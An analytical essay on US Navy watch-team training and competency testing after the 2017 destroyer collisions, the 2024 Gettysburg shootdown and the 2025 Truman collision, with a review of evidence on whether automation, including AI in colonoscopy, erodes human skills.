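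Simulators that link a bridge to a CIC would let the two teams practice the conversation that never took place on the Fitzgerald. The simulators ashore had no CIC in 2017, and Goulette's list of trainers at the new centers doesn't include one either. An instructor can play the CIC, but then the ship's CIC team gets no practice.

Workshops at sea may do more for teamwork because the whole crew is there. A retired or senior officer who has held a major command watches the ship's officers at work and assesses them. The workshops cover bridge resource management, which means making full use of the people and instruments available to the bridge.

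### The 2018 check of officers of the deck

Between January and March 2018, the Surface Warfare Officers School tested 164 officers of the deck from 61 ships, chosen at random from those who had qualified during their first tour. They were required to take part. *Measurement and Analysis of Officer of the Deck Competency* (Cunha and Dearth, 2019), a Naval Postgraduate School study prepared for the school, describes what each officer had to do.

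After written tests on the rules of the road and on seamanship, the officer took over the watch in a simulator and drove through a moderately busy traffic separation scheme. School staff played the conning officer and the junior officer of the deck, wearing civilian clothes so that their higher rank would not intimidate the officer being tested. An officer who had already commanded a ship played the captain and graded the run. The officer being tested had to set up the radar and electronic charts, choose maneuvers, call the captain and talk to other ships.

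| Overall grade | Officers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No concerns | 27 | 16% |
| Some concerns | 108 | 66% |
| Significant concerns | 29 | 18% |

Vice Admiral Richard Brown, who commanded the surface force in the Pacific, called the results "sobering", according to Stars and Stripes' *Glaring deficiencies and decision paralysis*. Navy Times' *Troubling US Navy review finds widespread shortfalls in basic seamanship* (2018) reports that many officers struggled to act decisively when a collision was imminent. The Fitzgerald's bridge team had failed in the same way. School officials told the GAO that the officers in the lowest group had broken fundamental rules and probably should not have been qualified.

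Brown said ships' captains had offered their "most seasoned" officers, but the Navy chose to test the most junior ones instead, according to The Washington Times (2018). The results therefore don't describe the average officer of the deck. But junior officers were the right people to test, because one who has the watch at 0130 is responsible for the whole ship.

This is much better evidence than Fort's test of 22 officers on the Fitzgerald because the participants were chosen at random. Based on this sample of 164, probably between 12 and 24 percent of such officers across the fleet would have raised significant concerns.

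The main weakness is the middle grade, "some concerns", which could mean a small slip or a serious gap. The press figure of nearly 85 percent of officers with shortcomings includes everyone who received that grade. Cunha and Dearth mostly treat the middle group as having passed, which gives a pass rate of 82 percent. They also criticize the school for using a single senior assessor in each port, because a strict assessor would make that port's officers look worse than they were.

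Practice seemed to help. Officers with more than 60 days on watch as OOD were 15 percentage points more likely to pass than those with fewer, after adjusting for several other differences. Many of the models left about 80 percent of the variation in scores unexplained. Twenty ships had at least one officer in the lowest group, and eight of those ships also had one in the highest, so a ship's training program can't fully explain its officers' scores.

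The school tested individuals, with its own staff filling the other bridge positions, and no CIC team took part in the exercise as described. A perfect score would have been little evidence that an officer would call her own ship's CIC, or that its team would have an answer.

### Scores since then

The school began testing officers again in spring 2019, and by July it had found no improvement among the first 38. Those officers had taken their basic course in 2017, before the Navy changed it, so their scores don't show whether the new training worked. The scores do suggest that two years of attention to safety had not by itself made officers better at driving ships. Cunha and Salazar (2020), in a second *Measurement and Analysis of Officer of the Deck Competency*, analyzed 66 officers tested in 2019 and found almost the same distribution of scores as in 2018.

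The median officer had spent 200 hours on watch, but one in 20 had spent 18 hours or less, the equivalent of four or five watches. Most had not stood a watch in the previous 90 days. This time Cunha and Salazar found no correlation between experience and skill. With 66 people, however, a correlation weaker than about 0.24 is hard to distinguish from chance, so this finding doesn't refute the 2018 result.

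An early sign that the new training worked came in 2018, when the school gave its test to 18 students from pilot runs of the new course. They had never served at sea, yet in some cases they did better than qualified OODs with more than a year aboard ship. But they had just spent weeks in simulators, and the test was also in a simulator. Their results after a tour at sea would be more informative.

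The GAO calculated that graduates of the six-week course would not reach that point until the middle of fiscal year 2024, and it urged the Navy to keep using the 2018 test until then. Instead, the Navy finished one more fleetwide round in April 2020 and then moved the testing into its ten career checks, which assess more than 1,500 officers a year as OOD. The Navy now has far more data, but the GAO had warned that scores from a different test that could affect officers' careers could not be compared with the 2018 results.

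This makes it hard to judge a claim by Captain James Harney, a training official for the surface force, that scores had been "trending upward" since 2019. Navy Times' *Surface warfare officers cautiously optimistic about changes since Fitz and McCain disasters* (2022) quotes him but gives no scores. Any improvement may mean that officers are handling ships better or that they are preparing harder for a test that can end their careers.

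The checks have stopped some officers from advancing. Department heads could once retake the ship-handling test for command as often as they liked. In 2018 the school limited them to three attempts, and five of the 256 it assessed that year were disqualified from advancing. Between 2019 and mid-2022, another 13 officers whom the Navy had already selected for command failed a check and did not take up their posts.

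By 2024 the GAO had closed all four of its recommendations on ship-driving training as implemented. The Navy had set up the surveys, checks, criteria and analysis that the auditors wanted, but this does not establish that officers had improved. Senior Navy officials told the GAO it could take 16 years or more to know whether the training was producing better captains, which would be about 2035 for officers who took the new course in 2019.

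Some of the best evidence about habits is anecdotal. One junior officer told Navy Times that he felt overwhelmed on the bridge one night and was "totally comfortable" calling his captain, who came up quickly and helped. The Fitzgerald's OOD had failed to call the captain. The junior officer also described a captain who took a bridge team off watch for retraining after an encounter with another ship that endangered nobody but made the captain uneasy. A few anonymous officers cannot represent the whole fleet, though they also spoke candidly to the newspaper about what was still wrong.

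### Too many officers for the available practice

More schooling does not give an officer more time on a real bridge. In early 2019, GAO auditors met in groups with about 225 officers on 12 ships. In one group, officers said they had qualified as officer of the deck without standing a watch at sea. In 17 of 24 groups, officers said that some of their colleagues got more practice than others before qualifying.

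One cause is that the Navy still commissions far more surface warfare officers than its ships need. The yearly intake was nearly twice the number of junior positions, according to Military Times' *Why can't the Navy keep its surface warfare officers* (2021). The Navy does this partly because so many leave. Pendleton found that 33 percent of surface warfare officers remained in the community after ten years, compared with 45 percent in similar Navy communities.

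Officers the GAO surveyed thought, by four to one, that specializing would prepare them better than the current path of rotating among jobs in different parts of a ship. The Navy studied the idea in 2022 and considered a trial. It had also collected more than 3,200 sets of data for judging whether overcrowding was reducing practice. As of December 2024, it had not updated the GAO on either effort.

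### The Gettysburg shoots down a friendly fighter

On 22 December 2024, the cruiser Gettysburg shot down a US Navy fighter over the Red Sea. It was in charge of air defense for the carrier Harry S. Truman and its escorts, which were fighting the Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen. At about 11:25 p.m., as the carrier's jets were returning, Gettysburg fired at two F/A-18s within about a minute. One missile narrowly missed, and the other hit a jet whose two aviators ejected without major injury. The cruiser also tracked a third F/A-18 but did not fire at it.

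The Navy released its investigation in December 2025. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) attributes the mistake to too little training between the cruiser and the rest of the group, poor cohesion within the group, and a lack of "forceful backup" aboard the cruiser. Forceful backup means speaking up when someone is making a dangerous mistake. The Navy's 2017 Comprehensive Review had called it a duty of every watchstander, from the most junior sailor to the captain.

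Press accounts of the 152-page investigation add detail about the CIC. The captain had a poor grasp of what was happening, and his CIC team could not help him regain a clear picture, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025). The Washington Times (2025) reports that the CIC watch had changed while the jets were returning. Sailors ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire, and the carrier and the cruiser gave the aircrews conflicting information, according to Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire*. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the cruiser had rejoined the carrier only three days earlier.

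Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025) reports that investigators judged the captain's decision to fire neither "reasonable" nor "prudent" given the information he had.

On both the Gettysburg and the Fitzgerald, the decision-maker misunderstood the situation and the CIC team did not correct the mistake. Air Force Times also describes a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment, which would have been familiar to the Fitzgerald's crew. Task & Purpose reports that investigators thought "physiological and psychological factors" may have made it harder for the Gettysburg's CIC team to understand events.

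The situations were otherwise very different. The Fitzgerald's CIC had no track of the ship that hit it, while the Gettysburg's was tracking the aircraft but misidentified them. The Fitzgerald's team had a whole watch to notice its mistake, but the Gettysburg's had only minutes, in a combat zone where holding fire could have been fatal if the aircraft had been missiles.

The shootdown is weak evidence about the reforms, since longer courses in ship driving don't teach a CIC to tell a fighter from a missile. It is more relevant to a common excuse for the Fitzgerald's CIC, that a team trained mainly for air defense will be less good at tracking merchant ships, because the Gettysburg's team failed at air defense itself. One mistake in a long campaign doesn't establish that CIC teams are generally poor at air defense, but it suggests that combat practice is not enough to make a team correct its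 captain.

### The Truman's collision

Less than two months later, on 12 February 2025, the Truman collided with a merchant ship, the Besiktas-M, near Port Said, Egypt. This accident was much more like the Fitzgerald's. The captain had told the OOD to notify him if a ship came within 1,000 yards. Task & Purpose reports that the OOD did not consult the captain or the CIC as the carrier passed other vessels. The carrier was making 19 knots where the plan called for 5, and the bridge team misjudged which way the merchant ship was turning.

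The Navy's investigators found that the watch teams had too little training and experience to recognize some of their mistakes. They also found that the captain, Dave Snowden, had "abdicated his responsibility" for safe navigation to the navigator and the OOD, according to Marine Corps Times' *Navy report on Truman crash cites fatigue, poor seamanship as factors* (2025). Fort had said much the same about the Fitzgerald's captain. The investigators could not interview the Besiktas-M's crew, so they could not fully assess how much that ship contributed. The Navy removed Snowden a week after the collision.

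gCaptain's *Aircraft Carrier USS Harry S. Truman Involved in Collision with Merchant Vessel* reports that the carrier was apparently not broadcasting on the Automatic Identification System (AIS). After 2017, the surface force's commander had told ships to transmit in heavy traffic, subject to their fleet commanders' policies. The carrier had recently been in combat and had a reason to hide its position, but doing so made it more important for its crew to track nearby ships.

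The Truman's officers may not have received the new training, so it is unclear whether the training was inadequate or had not reached this bridge. Carriers usually fill the OOD's position with officers on their second tour or from outside the surface warfare community, according to Cunha and Dearth, and the 2018 check included no carrier officers.

Nobody was hurt, largely by luck. The investigators wrote that the merchant ship would probably have broken into a compartment where 120 sailors were sleeping if it had struck 100 feet farther forward (quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Avoidable mishaps during USS Harry S Truman deployment could have been ‘catastrophic’*).

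### Why few accidents prove little

Harney also reported in 2022 that none of the 140 ships that had completed the bridge workshops had since suffered a mishap in the Navy's two most serious classes. This is limited evidence that the workshops worked, because major accidents were rare even when training was poor. The U.S. Navy's Comprehensive Review counted 12 in a decade.

If accidents happen at random at that rate of 1.2 a year, the chance of having none in t years is e^(−1.2t), which is 30 percent for one year and 9 percent for two. Suppose that Harney meant collisions and groundings, that his 140 ships would have had all of the fleet's accidents, and that an average of one year had passed since their workshops. Those ships would then have had a 30 percent chance of no accidents even if the workshops had achieved nothing. The actual chance would be higher, because other ships would have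 had some of the accidents.

A real improvement would take years to detect. If better training cut the accident rate in half, the Navy would expect three major accidents instead of six in five years. But a fleet that had not improved would have three or fewer about 15 percent of the time. Over ten years, the Navy would expect six accidents instead of 12, and a fleet that had not improved would still have a 5 percent or so chance of six or fewer. By then the number of ships, their time at sea and their missions would have changed too.

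The Truman's collision is a single accident, so it provides almost no evidence about whether the accident rate has gone up or down. The investigators' findings about how the watch team worked are much more informative than the collision itself.

The count also depends on how serious an accident must be for the Navy to include it. Two Navy ships were in collisions in 2019, one with a supply ship off Florida and the other with a merchant ship in Montreal. Neither collision caused serious damage or injuries, so a count of major accidents could leave both out. But the mistakes behind a minor collision may be as bad as those behind a fatal one.

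Close calls would be a better measure than collisions because they are much more common. The Fitzgerald had several on the night of its collision, and without the collision, people outside the ship might never have known about them. If the fleet recorded 100 dangerously close passes a year, a drop to 50 would be obvious within a year. But this only works if crews report close calls, and the Fitzgerald's watchstanders often did not even tell their captain.

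## Did automation erode the watch teams' skills?

Neither collision is good evidence that sailors lost a skill because a machine took it over. The Fitzgerald's radar team was doing by hand a job that a computer could have done, and the McCain's helmsman was too new to have had much skill to lose. Automation did contribute to the McCain's collision, through a console that few people aboard understood. It may also have weakened both crews by giving the Navy a reason to shrink them. Experiments on airline pilots and doctors suggest that people can lose skills when machines do the work, but the losses depend on the kind of skill, and some studies found none.

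### Why supervising a machine is hard

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, observed that designers often think of human operators as unreliable and automate whatever they can. The operator keeps the tasks that the designers could not work out how to automate, and also has to monitor the automatic system and take over when it isn't working. Bainbridge was writing mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft. Researchers still cite her argument, most recently in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026).

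Operators who take over from automation need skills they no longer practice. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level with a few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and makes it swing back and forth around the target. Physical skills deteriorate without use, so an expert who spends long enough only monitoring becomes a beginner again. If the process then behaves oddly, the operator may not be able to tell whether the cause is a fault or his own clumsy control. He also takes over only when something has already gone wrong, when the job requires more skill than usual.

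Knowledge fades too, because people recall best what they use often. Bainbridge also thought that people learn how a process behaves by controlling it and seeing the results, so classroom teaching alone is a poor substitute. The first people to supervise an automated plant had usually run it by hand, but their successors would not have. Operators also need to know what the process is currently doing. In manual plants, they might come in 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for it, but someone taking over in an emergency doesn't have that time.

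Bainbridge, citing experiments on vigilance, wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective attention on a display for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. An alarm can monitor the display instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Making the operator keep a log doesn't ensure attention either, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

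Lisanne Bainbridge concluded in her 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation" that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human help, may need the greatest investment in operator training. She suggested that operators control the process by hand for a short time each shift or practice on simulators, though simulators can't reproduce faults that nobody has anticipated.

The argument that automation erodes skills is persuasive, but it applies only where a machine has taken over a job. Machines had taken over less of the work on the two destroyers than one might expect. At the time of the collisions, sailors were steering both ships by hand, officers were choosing the courses and speeds, and the Fitzgerald's radar operators had automatic tracking switched off.

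### Five explanations and the evidence each needs

People who say that automation eroded the crews' skills could mean any of several things.

| Explanation | What it means | Evidence it would need |
|---|---|---|
| Disuse | People lose a skill they once had because a machine now does the task | They once did the task well, a machine then did it for them, and they now do it worse without the machine |
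| Missing training | Nobody teaches a skill because planners expect a machine to do the work | A gap in the training, and a link between that gap and the machine |
| Overtrust | Operators accept what a machine shows them without checking | They acted on a wrong display while a better source was available |
| Distrust | Operators leave off or ignore a machine that could help | The machine worked well enough to be useful, and using it could have changed the outcome |
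| Mode confusion | Operators lose track of what they have set a machine to do | Records show the machine in one state while the operators believed it was in another |

Deskilling, in the strict sense, happens only when a skill fades through disuse. Practice can restore that skill, but other problems need different remedies. If a sailor cannot tell from a screen which station is steering, for example, the main remedy is a better screen.

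No inquiry measured the same sailors' skills before and after they began using an automated system. Rear Admiral Fort's rules test and the 2018 simulator check tested each group of officers only once, so the scores can show that officers lacked a skill but not whether they ever had it. The Navy could now get better evidence by comparing regular career check scores for officers who served on ships with different bridge equipment, though it would have to adjust for their time at sea.

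### Skills lost, and skills never learned

Disuse is a poor explanation for the Fitzgerald radar team's problems. The operator who pressed a button 1,000 times an hour got plenty of practice at tracking ships by hand. A former officer estimated that most of the crew had joined recently, and Navy Times calls them "mostly green". Some may have brought good skills from other ships, but nobody has shown this.

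Using a maneuvering board is a better candidate for a skill lost through disuse. Radars and electronic displays can do the same calculation, and neither team on the Fitzgerald used a board that night, but this does not show that they were unable to. Investigators could have tested the watchstanders with a board and a set of bearings, as they tested the officers on the rules of the road, but no published account mentions such a test.

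On the McCain, the helmsman, Bordeaux, was still learning to steer. According to Miller and colleagues, the executive officer said the crew were "kind of rusty" at the procedure for splitting the controls. This procedure was part of operating the new console. The crew were rusty because they had seldom done it, not because automation had been doing it for them.

Anthony Gillilan, the boatswain's mate of the watch, comes closer to having lost a skill. He had been a helmsman on the cruiser Antietam, which had older controls. The McCain's touch screens made part of what he knew irrelevant as soon as he changed ships. Automation does cause this kind of loss, but it happens immediately, even to people in full practice, so regular practice on the old controls would not have prevented it.

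Missing training fits the evidence from both ships much better than skill erosion does. Gillilan told investigators that fellow chief petty officers on the McCain "just kind of went through it a little bit" with him. The chief responsible for training sailors on the system had received less than an hour of instruction. Bordeaux said he didn't know what many of the functions on the screen were for. On the Fitzgerald, operators had learned to tune a radar mostly from colleagues who didn't know how either.

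The link between those gaps and automation is less clear. The McCain's crew lacked training in how to use the new bridge system, while the usual worry about automation is that people never learn the job the machine replaced. The Navy told Congress that the system's key benefit was operating with fewer watchstanders and less work for each. That expectation could plausibly have made training seem less necessary, but no document quoted in the inquiries shows that anyone cut lessons for that reason.

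The link between automation and eroded skills is even weaker on the Fitzgerald. A radar operator has to choose a pulse length and adjust the controls with or without automatic tracking, and no published source suggests that the Navy had stopped teaching this properly because it expected a computer to do it.

### Too much trust, too little, and the wrong mode

The Fitzgerald's combat information center (CIC) team believed a radar picture that left out most of the ships around them, even though the camera and the Automatic Identification System (AIS) offered better information. This resembles overtrust in automation, but the team had built much of the picture manually, so they were trusting their own incomplete work at least as much as the machine.

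Distrust of automation is better documented. The Fitzgerald's crew left automatic tracking off because they thought it caused trouble, and they avoided the AIS laptop because it kept crashing. Avoiding AIS probably mattered more, because automatic tracking depended on a badly tuned radar, while AIS received the Crystal's own broadcasts and did not need radar. The crew's dislike of the laptop was understandable, since it had failed completely at least once beforehand and they had to wait for a new one in the mail. But it was working well enough on the night of the collision to show the Crystal, and someone who had checked it earlier could have given the officer of the deck the Crystal's name, course and speed.

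The McCain's captain, Commander Sanchez, also had good reasons to distrust the system. His ship had had false steering alarms, and the system had a known weakness in heavy traffic. Miller and colleagues report that in 2014 the Navy found that one component malfunctioned when it tracked more than 150 ships. The Navy told sailors to delete ships before the total got that high, and to disconnect AIS when it supplied too much data. A captain entering the Singapore Strait could reasonably want to rely on such a system as little as possible.

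Sanchez's distrust made mode confusion more likely because backup manual mode lacked the two-person safeguard against accidental transfers, as The Maritime Executive's *NTSB Releases Its Analysis of the USS John S McCain Collision* notes. The false alarms had also made it easy for the bridge team to believe the steering had really failed.

Mode confusion has the strongest evidence of the five explanations, and nearly all of it comes from the McCain. The system's logs show that the lee helm station had the steering while the helmsman believed nobody did, and that the two propeller shafts were running separately while the lee helmsman believed he had linked them. On the Fitzgerald, the CIC team didn't know the SPS-67 radar was in long pulse, but they don't seem to have believed it was in short pulse. Most had probably not thought about the setting at all, which is closer to a lack of training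 than to mode confusion.

The U.S. Navy's Comprehensive Review adds that when steering or engine control seems to fail, officers need to concentrate on nearby ships and on warning them by radio or signal, and leave the diagnosis to someone else. Some ships post technicians on the bridge for difficult passages for this reason. On the McCain, the captain and executive officer spent most of the three minutes trying to work out why the ship was turning. Although the steering system was working, they faced Bainbridge's problem of having to diagnose a machine while doing its job.

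### What experiments on pilots have found

If skills do fade under automation, it matters which ones fade first. In a 1971 study, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots until they were proficient at flying on instruments, kept them from flying for four months, then retested them. The pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the controls well, but they were significantly worse at mental work such as remembering procedures and keeping track of where the aircraft was.

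Those pilots had stopped flying altogether. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) studied pilots who still flew often but let computers do much of the work. They put 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots, with an average of almost 18,000 flying hours, in a simulator and turned off different parts of the automation. They also secretly disabled the warnings for failed instruments. A second pilot beside them carried out orders but offered no advice.

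| Task without the usual automation | Significant errors |
|---|---|
| Staying on course by hand during the arrival | 1 of 48 attempts |
| Holding the assigned speed by hand during the arrival | 7 of 48 attempts |
| Setting the final approach course | 4 of 16 pilots |
| Recognizing the point for breaking off a landing | 7 of 16 pilots |
| Flying the correct heading after breaking off | 6 of 16 pilots |
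| Holding altitude with a faulty altimeter | 12 of 16 pilots |
| Avoiding a stall warning with false airspeed readings | 15 of 16 pilots |

Only one pilot navigated through the whole arrival and approach without a significant error. Casner and colleagues concluded that hand-eye skills last fairly well but that mental skills fade unless people use them. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors, with a correlation of 0.56. If wandering attention is the cause, pilots might keep their skills by closely following what the computer does. With only 16 pilots, however, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8.

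The study did not measure how good these pilots had been before they relied on automation. For navigation, the inference that they had lost skill is fairly strong, because all 16 said they had trained extensively with the older equipment and none still practiced with it. The inference is weaker for instrument failures, because three of the pilots had little early training in puzzling instrument readings, and those who practiced them at their airlines did no better than the rest. Some may never have learned to handle such failures well.

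One result looks more like the McCain's trouble than like skill loss. After breaking off a landing, pilots who steered by hand but left the automatic throttle and steering guidance on missed their assigned speed in 12 of 32 attempts. With all of it off, they missed it in two of 32. Mixing manual and automatic control was harder than fully manual control, perhaps because the pilots did not understand how the automatic throttle behaved on its own. Sanchez's choice of a partly manual mode may have had a similar drawback.

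*Flying the Needles* (2016) describes a larger experiment in which 126 randomly selected airline pilots flew a landing approach by hand without computer guidance. It concluded that automation erodes fine control. This doesn't flatly contradict Casner and colleagues, who also saw some rustiness and had too few pilots to detect small losses. The concern is greatest for long-haul crews, but they also make only a few flights a month, so worse flying could come from flying less as well as from automation.

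If ship handling follows the same pattern, a helmsman's feel for the wheel should last longer than an officer's ability to keep track of several ships or work out why a console isn't responding as expected. The serious mistakes on both destroyers were mostly mental. Losing those skills through disuse would lead to such mistakes, and so would never having learned them properly, so the pattern doesn't distinguish the two.

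### Evidence from ships and hospitals

The best recent experiment with seafarers tested whether they notice a failure, not whether they have lost a skill. *Investigating the Impact of Seafarer Training in the Autonomous Shipping Era* (2025) describes how researchers at Newcastle University put 60 seafarers, half qualified officers and half cadets, on watch in a bridge simulator with the autopilot on. After twelve and a half minutes the compass began to drift, which turned the ship to port by one degree a minute while the main display still showed the intended heading. A second compass showed the actual heading. Five minutes before the exercise ended, an alarm warned that the ship was off its track.

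Only 18 of the 60 participants noticed the fault, half of them only after the alarm. The quickest took more than six and a half minutes to notice it. To imitate a real bridge, the researchers gave everyone paperwork and made alarms sound every five minutes, so the relevant one may not have stood out.

Before the exercise, each participant watched a five-minute video. One covered the technology, while the other covered complacency and the tendency to trust automation too much. People who watched the video on complacency did better, and even the cadets among them outperformed qualified officers who had watched the technical one. This suggests that a short lesson can reduce overtrust. Everyone watched one of the videos, so the experiment doesn't show how either group would have done with no lesson. It also doesn't show whether the benefit lasts beyond the same day.

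Seafarers worry about losing skills. Researchers in Norway analyzed comments from 1,009 captains and mates, according to Norwegian SciTech News' *Here’s why seafarers have little confidence in autonomous ships* (2026). Many feared becoming mentally lazy and depending too much on the technology. One wrote that crews were becoming lazy because they expected an alarm for everything. These are experienced people describing their own work, but most of the comments were about autonomous ships, which hardly exist yet, and people do not always judge their own skills well.

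Medical research includes more direct tests. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish centers that introduced AI in late 2021. The AI marked possible growths on the screen during colonoscopies, and the centers used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4 percent of the earlier examinations and 22.4 percent of the later ones.

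These doctors had each done more than 2,000 examinations, so they clearly had the skill to begin with. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex. But the doctors found advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, as often as before. They were also much busier. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), pointed out that examinations had risen from 795 to 1,382. The researchers did not adjust for workload, so fatigue or haste could explain part of the drop.

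A Norwegian trial of AI in colonoscopy found no lasting loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after their use of AI. Six experienced doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimeters or more in 28.3 percent of patients before and 27.2 percent after, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Seven less experienced doctors improved from 31.9 percent to 39.5 percent with the AI, but after adjustment for differences between patients, most of that gain disappeared when the AI was removed.

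Both results may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss of skill may be temporary and disappear once people work without help again. Or the experienced Norwegian doctors may never have relied on the AI, since it did not improve their results even when it was on. In that case, using it was unlikely to erode their skills.

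Other evidence is mixed. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls another colonoscopy study reassuring. Doctors' unaided detection did not decline over three years in that study, though improvement over time could have hidden a loss. But Scientific American reports that reliance on AI degrades the abilities of doctors and software engineers. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviewed research on doctors' reasoning and concluded that it does not yet establish how large or lasting such harm is, which is the fairest reading of the medical evidence so far.

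If lost skills do return once people go back to working unaided, that is another reason to doubt that disuse explains the radar team's poor skills on the Fitzgerald. A team that had been tracking by hand for some time should have regained any skill it had lost through automatic tracking. The comparison is loose, because those doctors had colleagues and standards that kept them good at the job, while the Fitzgerald's operators had few people to relearn from.

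### The case for an indirect effect

Automation could have harmed the crews by reducing their training, even if no one forgot skills they already had. In the 2000s, the Navy cut crews under optimal manning and expected new equipment to make up for some of the lost sailors. Smaller crews had less time to train and fewer experienced sailors to teach newcomers. Many of the petty officers and department heads of 2017 had learned their jobs in those years, and they then taught the watchstanders on the two destroyers. On this account, the harm came through budget decisions about crew size, so the Fitzgerald suffered from automation even though it lacked the new equipment.

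The Comprehensive Review gives this some support. The reviewers warned that designers tend to add automation for its "economic benefits", such as smaller crews, without considering people who are skilled on the old equipment. Alternate modes of control add flexibility, but operators have to remember which mode is on and make decisions without knowing how far to trust the system. As a result, the reviewers wrote, even a change intended only to make equipment more reliable can have the opposite effect once its operators are taken into account, and a test of normal operations may never reveal the danger. They recommended that the Navy include human performance when it predicts how reliable newly automated equipment will be.

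These warnings describe the McCain's console well, but they aren't about sailors losing skills, and they don't establish that automation caused the smaller crews. The order of events makes that doubtful, because the Navy began changing its watch practices to use fewer people in 2001 and the first destroyers didn't get the integrated bridge equipment until 2011. At most, the Navy cut crews because it expected automation to replace sailors. It also cut them by assuming longer working hours, and it shortened officers' schooling to save money, neither of which required new bridge equipment. The desire to save money could have led to the automation, the smaller crews and the shorter schooling without any of them causing the others.

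Critics of the automation theory can also argue that tight budgets, a heavy schedule and weak oversight are enough to explain the collisions. The timing supports this explanation. The reviewers judged that ships based in Japan had enough resources for their missions until 2015, when demand rose sharply, especially for ballistic missile defense. The Seventh Fleet held no scheduling conferences after November 2016. Over two fiscal years, it rescheduled, canceled or shortened 16 of 34 planned maintenance periods. Crews had been smaller earlier in the decade, yet the accidents clustered in 2017, two years after the missions increased.

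The location of the accidents also supports blaming scheduling and oversight. All four of the 2017 accidents involved ships in the western Pacific, where the schedule was worst, even though optimal manning affected destroyers throughout the Navy and ships based in the United States had the new bridge system years before the McCain. The NTSB also blamed the McCain collision mainly on the Navy's inadequate oversight.

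These arguments don't rule out an indirect effect of automation, because a heavy schedule does more damage to a crew that is already weak. Sailors who had learned from good teachers might have coped with the pace of 2017. But showing that automation caused the shortage of good teachers would require evidence that the Navy would have kept larger crews or longer courses if it had not expected the new equipment, and the published inquiries contain none. The simpler explanation for the Fitzgerald collision is that the Navy wanted to save money and then sent its ships on too many missions. The indirect effect is less important in the McCain collision because the console contributed directly.

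### From ship handling to air defense

Neither collision involved an automated weapons engagement, so any lesson for people who supervise Aegis air defense has to come by analogy. In some ways Bainbridge's argument fits air defense better than steering, because most crews rarely face a real attack, while a helmsman steers every day. Aircraft and missiles also move too fast for a team to plot them all by hand, so the team depends on the computer's tracks.

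Watch teams also have very little time. A missile flying at 600 knots covers 20 nautical miles in two minutes. The McCain's bridge team spent longer than that without knowing which station controlled the steering. Bainbridge thought that people could take over from a machine if they had several minutes to work out what was happening, but that failures requiring a response within seconds needed a reliable automatic system. She also doubted that anyone could check a fast computer's decisions one by one. At best, a supervisor can judge whether a decision looks acceptable. For example, a tactical action officer who can't repeat the computer's calculations might still notice that it has marked an aircraft as hostile when the aircraft is flying where friendly jets are due to land.

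Other differences make air defense a stronger case for the Navy. The reviewers considered the CIC better designed than the bridge and wrote that seamanship had to compete for time with increasingly complex combat missions. A crew that neglected navigation to practice missile defense could still be good at missile defense. But these two crews may not have been, since many of their ships' warfare certifications had expired by June 2017.

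The findings about upkeep and teamwork apply best to air defense, because the same people work in the same room whether they are tracking merchant ships or missiles. In either job, a team could get used to a broken control, learn a false belief from the previous watch, or stop talking to the bridge. The two ships also show how a system's false alarms and crashes can lead people to stop using it while it is still partly useful. But the collisions don't show how quickly people lose air defense skills, because there is no clear evidence that anyone involved had lost a skill.

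The Gettysburg's shootdown of a friendly fighter in 2024 is closer evidence, but the published accounts don't show deskilling either, because they report no test of whether the ship's CIC team had once been better at identifying aircraft.

The Navy could test this directly in a simulator. Instructors could give some of the aircraft false labels, leave the correct information on another display, and count how many teams noticed. They could then repeat the test after months of routine watches in which only one group practiced identification by hand, to measure how much skill teams lost and how much practice helped. Casner and colleagues' altimeter test suggests that instructors should record what teams do after checking the other display, as well as whether they check it. All five pilots who failed to look at a second altimeter strayed from their altitude, but so did seven of the 11 who looked.
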